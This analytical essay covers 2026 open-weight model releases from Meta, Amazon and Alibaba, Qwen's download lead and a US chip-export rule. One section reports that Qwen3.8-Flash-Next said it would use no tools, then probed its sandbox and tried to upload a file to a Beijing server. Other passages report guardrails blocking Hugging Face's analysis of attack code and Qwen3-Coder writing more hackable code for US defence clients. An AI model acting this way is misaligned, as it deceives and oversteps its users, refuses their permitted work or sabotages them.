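On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open language model since Llama. The model has 30 billion parameters and is distilled from the closed Muse Spark. Meta designed it for agents that run on a user's own machine, such as coding tools and personal assistants. It uses the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calls this a step up from the old Llama licences.

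Open Source For You's *Meta Open Sources Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the model runs offline on a single consumer graphics card. This must refer to a quantised version, because the full model needs about 60 gigabytes. Meta itself published GGUF copies, and popular tools such as vLLM and llama.cpp supported the model from the first day. Alibaba had long launched Qwen models much the same way.

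Muse Glimmer uses all its parameters for every token, so Raschka considers Qwen3.6-27B the fair comparison in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. Muse Glimmer scored higher on 12 of the 22 tests and clearly led in using software tools (75.5 to 62.5 on MCP Atlas), but it did worse at operating a computer (65.9 to 75.6 on OSWorld-Verified). It can process about 131,000 tokens at a time, half as many as the Qwen model. Meta had roughly matched Qwen3.6-27B, but Alibaba released its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, four days later.

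There is no sign yet that Muse Glimmer has reversed Meta's decline. In September, the model's first full month, The Stochastic Parrot counted about a fifth fewer downloads of models built on Meta's models than a year earlier, though one month is too little to judge the model.

Meta had also promised in August to open its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The release took about nine weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. The model is for coding and long tasks that an agent carries out alone.

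Meta promotes it as a model that can run on a desktop setup of two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model would need about 1,630 gigabytes, more than the two machines have together, so owners have to run a quantised version. The licence is narrower than Muse Glimmer's, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but evidently not all, use the model for free.

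### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, an open model for coding and other complex business tasks, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run it. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, reports that Amazon saw a gap in the market for a capable open model from a trusted US organisation.

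Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo came first on all three of Amazon's internal coding tests but on only one of nine public tests, and Kimi led the other eight. Amazon didn't include a Qwen model, although Alibaba had opened the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max in August. Amazon's choice of models suggests it regards Moonshot and Z.ai as its main Chinese competitors among very large open models.

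Amazon's business model for Ergo is similar to the one Joe Tsai described for Alibaba, and Amazon is also designing its chips and models together. But Amazon's licence protects its income better than Apache 2.0 protects Alibaba's. A company that has had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, including its affiliates' revenue, needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell access to Ergo, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Alibaba would therefore need Amazon's consent to sell access to Ergo, while Amazon can sell access to Qwen3 without Alibaba's. This restriction may slow Ergo's adoption, because fewer hosts will offer it.

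### Which Qwen models they compete with

The table groups the main US releases by size. The last column divides the 1.32 billion downloads of Qwen models in the May lists among the same size classes. The largest class also includes Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the company Thinking Machines released under Apache 2.0 in July, according to the investor Tunguz.

| Size class | Main US releases | Share of Qwen's listed downloads |
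|---|---|---|
| Under 10B | Small Gemma models | 88% |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b, Nemotron 3 Nano, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer | 8% |
| 50–100B | None of those above | 2% |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super | 1% |
| Over 250B | Inkling, Muse Spark Open, Ergo | 0.3% |

Models with one to five billion parameters account for about half of Qwen's listed downloads. The only US models in the top ten for this size range are three from Llama 3.2. Together they have 163 million downloads, about a quarter as many as the seven Qwen models in the top ten. Most newer American releases don't compete for these users.

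The largest models can have little effect on the download ranking. Models above 70 billion parameters accounted for 3% of the Hub's measured downloads in 2026, according to theCUBE Research. They could still get substantial paid use through hosting services.

### American models with Chinese foundations

In early 2026, US companies based most of their open releases above 100 billion parameters on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire's summary of the Hugging Face data. Some were conversions for particular chips, like the ones AMD publishes, while others involved more work. The US programming software company Cursor made its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, as Interconnects notes.

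Chinese companies also build on US models. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate its R1 model, and the resulting model has been downloaded 4.6 million times. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where the organisation that released it has its headquarters, which they acknowledge is an imperfect proxy. Under that rule, DeepSeek's version of Llama is Chinese and Composer is American.

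The idea of two national camps fits the companies that train base models much better than the people who use them. When an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems, the company tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but their safety guardrails blocked the work. The team finished the analysis on its own machines with a quantised copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. A task like that required a capable model that nobody else could switch off or restrict.

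American companies get expensive base models for free under this arrangement, but they also depend on it. Nobody can take back the weights they already have, though a Chinese laboratory could keep its next model closed. US policy is another risk. Some people in US politics have talked about banning open models, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, and a ban that covered Chinese weights would disrupt the American products built on them.

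### Whether US companies should compete

Nathan Lambert started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025, after a summer of strong Chinese releases, to argue for more US investment in open models. Researchers, start-ups and governments increasingly rely on these models as basic infrastructure, so the developers of the most popular ones influence what others build. The project argues that the US gave up that influence when Llama stalled and needs new models good enough to replace Llama.

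The argument doesn't depend on the US overtaking Qwen in downloads, which Interconnects thought looked impossible in 2026. Interconnects sees the best opening in large models, where Qwen is relatively weak and where many US start-ups look for models to fine-tune. On that view, Ergo and Muse Spark Open are sensible releases, even if they barely affect the download ranking. The success of gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super also suggests that developers will adopt a good American model when one exists.

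Meta similarly argues that open weights are vital to American competitiveness and protect against regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

The commercial reply is that US companies can earn more from closed models, so they have little reason to give good ones away. Customers might pay for a closed model because it fails less often. In Amazon's own test of coding tasks, Ergo passed 65.4% at an average cost of $1.41 per task, while Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 passed 85.3% at roughly ten times the cost, or about $14. On 100 tasks, Ergo would save about $1,270 but fail 20 more. If each extra failure costs the customer more than about $64 in staff time or delay, the closed model is cheaper overall. An hour of a skilled programmer's work can easily cost that much.

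The companies' behaviour mostly fits the reply. Amazon still sells Anthropic's models alongside Ergo. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied the US government for help against competitors that use large-scale distillation.

This is a good reason for OpenAI or Anthropic to keep their best models closed, but it doesn't really answer the ATOM Project. The benefits Lambert has in mind go mostly to researchers and start-ups who pay the developer nothing, so a company's revenue is a poor measure of them. The reply does imply that open models will come mainly from companies with something else to sell, or from nonprofits such as Ai2. Nvidia and Amazon sell processors and computing time, but a model that runs on an ordinary laptop needs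 little of either, so they have less reason than Google to compete with Qwen's small models, which account for most of its downloads.

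## Closed flagships, security doubts and chip rules

Alibaba closed its very large models while Meta and Amazon were publishing theirs. It launched Qwen4-Max, its most capable model, on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights private. Three weeks earlier, the Canadian AI company Cohere had reported worrying behaviour by one of Alibaba's open models. On the day of the launch, the US government filed a rule that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. None of these developments mainly affects the small models behind Qwen's download lead, but all of them could affect those models indirectly.

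### Which Max models Alibaba has opened

Customers can use Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's apps or its API, which costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba has usually kept its Max models closed, so TNW's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) is only partly right when it contrasts the model with earlier, open-weight Qwen flagships.

| Launch | Model | Weights |
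|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Alibaba also sold Qwen3.7-Max through its API in 2026, and it is unclear whether the company ever published the weights. Qwen3.8-Max, presumably the model in CNA's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026), therefore looks like the exception. The confusion comes partly from the word "flagship", which in the Qwen3 generation could mean the largest open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, or the closed Qwen3-Max above it.

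Alibaba has a clear commercial reason to keep Qwen4-Max's weights closed. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, as many as Qwen3.8-Max, but the average cost per task in Alibaba's own test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* that the model activates 71 billion parameters at a time and needed up to 49% fewer tokens than its predecessor on a set of coding tasks. If the weights were open, other cloud companies could offer their customers the same savings.

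But customers who want open weights have alternatives. Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, which has open weights, scored 67.2. Qwen4-Max did better on another coding test, DeepSWE, scoring 75.7, just ahead of Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. Tencent published the weights of its new Hy4 model four days after the Qwen4-Max launch. A start-up that wants to fine-tune a very large model can use Kimi K3.1 or Hy4, and the result will count as a derivative of that model rather than of Qwen.

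In a report of 20 November on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes free distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and adds that "the monetization phase has begun". Closing Qwen4-Max fits that description. But charging for its best model isn't new for Alibaba, which was already selling a closed Max model in January 2025, months before Qwen led the download rankings.

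The Qwen team's head has also left, and their new company, Pragmatik Labs, raised money in November at a $5 billion valuation, according to a headline in TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). No public evidence links the departure to release policy.

### Will the small models stay open?

Alibaba loses almost no downloads directly by closing its flagship, since its largest models account for well under 1% of the listed total. It still has the weights, so it can still use Qwen4-Max to train small models through distillation. Other laboratories can only train on the text that the API returns, which contains less information than the full set of probabilities behind each token. Closing the flagship may therefore help Alibaba's small models stay ahead of their rivals.

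Alibaba said at the launch that smaller open models would be available "soon", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The Qwen4 collection on Hugging Face already includes Qwen4-35B-A3B, so Alibaba has kept at least part of that promise. Models below 10 billion parameters matter most because they account for most of Qwen's downloads. In the Qwen3.5 generation, they came out two weeks after the largest model.

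Alibaba would threaten its lead more by applying the same policy further down the range. It could do this by changing the licence, without closing any models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released on 24 August, uses a Qwen Community License instead of Apache 2.0 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). People had still downloaded it more than three million times by late October, but the licence could discourage companies from building products on it.

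Closing the top model also removes the last step of the path theCUBE Research describes, in which a developer starts with a small Qwen model and moves up to larger ones in the same family. A company that outgrows its open Qwen4 model now has to pay Alibaba for the API or switch to another developer's weights, so Alibaba gains if most choose the API.

### What Cohere observed

Cohere's report also involves Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere was running the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads malware into a temporary folder with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs it.

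The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

1. It listed the contents of a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
3. It read the machine's network settings.
4. It tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing.

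The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, a test environment, had no internet access. Cohere warned that on an ordinary developer's laptop the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". The server might still have rejected the file, which contained nothing confidential.

Cohere put the frequency at fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a normal detection rule. At that rate, a company whose agents make a million calls a day could see up to ten attempts. The number could easily be much lower, because most agents don't handle tasks that involve moving suspicious files.

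Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers consulted by TechCrunch thought a training quirk was more likely, and the details support that view. Alibaba may well have trained the model on agent tasks that ran on its own cloud, where saving a result to a storage bucket would be routine. A prompt about curl and temporary folders could then have led the model to repeat commands it had learned in training. Placeholder text would also have little value to a spy, though someone planning a theft might test the connection first.

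Cohere sells competing models, including versions that customers run privately, so it benefits if companies distrust Qwen. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst telling TNW that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". This is a broad claim to base on a rare result from one model.

Cornelißen reports that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October and had not answered questions from VentureBeat and The Register. When it launched Qwen4-Max three weeks later, it stressed safety, saying it had removed training data that would improve the model's attack skills and added training to reduce the risk of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those measures deal with what users might ask a model to do, but Cohere's complaint was about what an agent does without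 being asked.

No independent laboratory appears to have repeated the test, although anyone with enough hardware can, because the weights are public. Researchers could run similar prompts several hundred thousand times, with confidential-looking files in some folders and worthless ones in others. If the model mostly picked out the confidential files, the innocent explanation would look weak, but if it sent placeholder texts whatever the folders contained, training would be the likely cause. Researchers couldn't run this experiment as freely on a closed model, because its owner could change it or cut off their access.

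### Tests of censorship and code security

Two other companies published tests of Qwen in the same month, and each also released its own modified version of a Qwen model. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) covers both.

One of them, Interpretic AI, put political questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese and recorded how often the model censored its answers. On 31 October it published a version of the model with the censorship removed. There is little doubt that Qwen avoids some subjects. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) gives Tiananmen Square and Winnie the Pooh, a nickname for Xi Jinping, as examples. It remains uncertain how often this happens in ordinary use and whether it affects subjects that aren't obviously political.

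The other company, Hirundo, tested whether Qwen3-Coder's code depends on the client. It named a client in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and then asked for an application. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that the code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the client was a US defence contractor than when it was a Chinese organisation. If that is a relative increase and, for example, 20% of the applications for the Chinese client had a serious flaw, about 24% of those for the US client would.

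A difference of that size would matter to a defence contractor, but it doesn't show that Alibaba intended it. A model can pick up associations between countries and styles of code from its training data. Testing many more clients would help identify the cause, especially if they included American companies with no link to defence and organisations in neutral countries. If the code got worse only for US military clients, deliberate training would be more plausible. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no third-party replication of either company's results and no response from the Qwen team.

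Official evaluations would be more convincing than tests by companies that publish alternatives, and Alibaba could also publish more safety results itself. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results at or before launch. The companies may have run private tests, and the figures don't separate Alibaba from the others.

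Alibaba's large catalogue makes this harder to fix. A safety result for a 32B model doesn't automatically hold for the 0.6B model distilled from it or for a copy compressed to four bits per parameter, let alone for the tens of thousands of versions made by other people.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Cohere's warning is for companies that assume their data can't leave the building if they run an open model on their own servers. That is nearly right, but it depends on what else is on the server. Model weights can't send data by themselves. The model produces text, and a leak requires separate software that runs some of that text as commands and a network connection that lets those commands through.

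The risks differ according to who runs the model:

| Risk | On the user's own machines | Through another host, such as Amazon | Through Alibaba's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba receives the prompts | Not in normal use | Not in normal use | Yes |
| An agent contacts an outside server | If it can run commands and reach the internet | The same | The same |
| Censored answers or weaker code | Yes, but the user can retrain the model | Yes | Yes |
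| Someone changes or withdraws the model | Only the user can | The host can | Alibaba can |

The first risk is the main argument against a ministry or defence company using the API. The prompts go to a Chinese company even if the server is in Singapore, so the customer has to trust Alibaba to handle them properly. Someone who runs the weights locally can deal with the second risk by blocking outgoing connections except to approved addresses, as Cohere's sandbox did. That precaution is sensible for any agent, whoever trained the model.

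The third risk stays with the model wherever it runs. A firewall can't detect when the model leaves out a sentence about Tiananmen Square or writes a login page carelessly. But only users who run the model locally can change it, as Interpretic AI and Hirundo did.

Most of the small models behind Qwen's download total are less exposed to the second risk. A 0.6B model that sorts complaints into categories usually has no tools, and an embedding model doesn't write commands. A buyer who assessed each use separately might therefore ban Qwen agents from sensitive networks but keep the complaint classifier.

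Governments may not be that selective. In their foreword to the House report, the committee chairmen compare Chinese AI models with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost billions of dollars. If Congress treated Qwen the same way, it would presumably restrict models by country of origin, whether they were small classifiers or large agents.

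These are still proposals. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations begin with building an American alternative and finding out which models are in use, and also include "durable rules" and work with allies.

Carriers had to send people up masts to replace Huawei's equipment, while a developer can often replace a small model by changing a line of code and repeating some tests. But a ban on Qwen would be harder to enforce than one on Huawei's equipment, because a company may not know that a product it bought contains a renamed, fine-tuned copy of Qwen. These differences suggest that a US ban could quickly reduce the number of new projects using Qwen, while existing copies kept running and perhaps generating downloads.

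It is too early to tell whether the October reports have affected Qwen's popularity. The Stochastic Parrot's monthly download shares, for instance, end in September.

### The US chip rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the November rule. The rule extends US controls, which had concentrated on where advanced chips go, to cover who uses them remotely. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits by renting computing in third countries.

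The rule took effect on 19 November and has two main parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the text, describes both in detail.

**Remote access.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid it.

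Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule describes these countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

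989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is a lot for a company that wants to run an open model for its customers, but very little for training a flagship. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

training time = 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

With 760 H100s to itself, running at 40% of their top speed, Alibaba would need about 590 days to train a model with 71 billion active parameters, like Qwen4-Max, on 36 trillion tokens, the amount it used for Qwen3. A 4B model would take 33 days. Alibaba could therefore train the kind of model that brings in most of its downloads even on overseas computing that needs no licence.

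The rule does much more damage to the cloud business. Four of the five named countries have Alibaba Cloud regions, which contain 14 of its 16 availability zones in Southeast Asia. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's data centres and sees Malaysia as especially exposed, according to South Korea's inews24. Wu told investors that Alibaba needed more time to assess the effect on its overseas cloud business, as Eastmoney's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正在评估算力出口规则对海外云业务的影响* (2026) reports.

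This would hurt the distribution that Rai credits for Qwen's lead, but it might not hurt the lead itself, because the rule applies to chips and doesn't restrict the use of Chinese weights. A company in Jakarta that couldn't rent enough processors from Alibaba to run Qwen could download the weights and run them on Amazon's servers, since Amazon's exemption lets it keep adding chips there. Alibaba would lose the hosting fee, but the Hub would record another download.

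### Can Alibaba's own chips fill the gap?

Alibaba may lower its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Wu said on 19 November that capital spending might also fall somewhat because computing policies had changed so much in different regions, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He also said Alibaba would invest more aggressively in Chinese chips and their supply chain.

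Most of those chips are to come from T-Head. Alibaba is already using T-Head chips to train the next generation of Qwen, and Model Studio runs some models for customers on Chinese-made chips, TechNode reports. Since August, Alibaba Cloud has rented out systems based on T-Head's M890 that can run models with more than two trillion parameters, according to 饶. That is large enough for Qwen4-Max. T-Head's next chip, the V900, is due in the first quarter of 2027.

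Reports differ on whether T-Head's chips are ready for the largest training runs. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes Wu as saying that current chips "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of very large models. Yicai Global reports that he expects full support by the first quarter of 2027. Either way, Alibaba seems fairly close to being able to train a flagship without American chips.

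Getting enough chips will probably take longer. Wu expects T-Head to reach large-scale production during 2027 and 2028, and to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. 凤凰网 points out that Alibaba's supply will be constrained until then. Reports of the call give no production volumes, so they don't show how much of the shortfall T-Head could cover in 2027.

The rule may also make it harder to manufacture the chips outside China, because it tightens the checks that foreign chip factories and packaging companies must make when they produce advanced chips for designers from restricted countries. T-Head's output would then depend more on what factories in China can make, a limit Alibaba can't remove by designing a better chip.

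Overseas cloud customers may have to wait longest for T-Head's best chips. Alibaba will give priority to its own model development and close partners, Yicai Global reports, and will buy more chips from other Chinese producers to run models for users.

Tencent has the same problem and has been more open about the effect on its models. Its president, Martin Lau, said Chinese chips should be enough to run existing models, particularly smaller ones, but the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Qwen's development. The brokerage Mizuho expects the rule to delay Alibaba's cloud growth without changing the case for investing in the company, and thinks a shortage of computing power could help keep cloud prices up.

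If Alibaba has to ration chips, cutting its small open models would save little computing. By the estimate above, pretraining a 4B model takes about 6% as much computing as pretraining a model like Qwen4-Max. A delay to the flagship could hurt the small models more, because Alibaba trains them partly on the output of its large ones. Even then, Qwen would lose ground only to developers that have better access to chips and want to publish models that fit on a laptop, most obviously Google.
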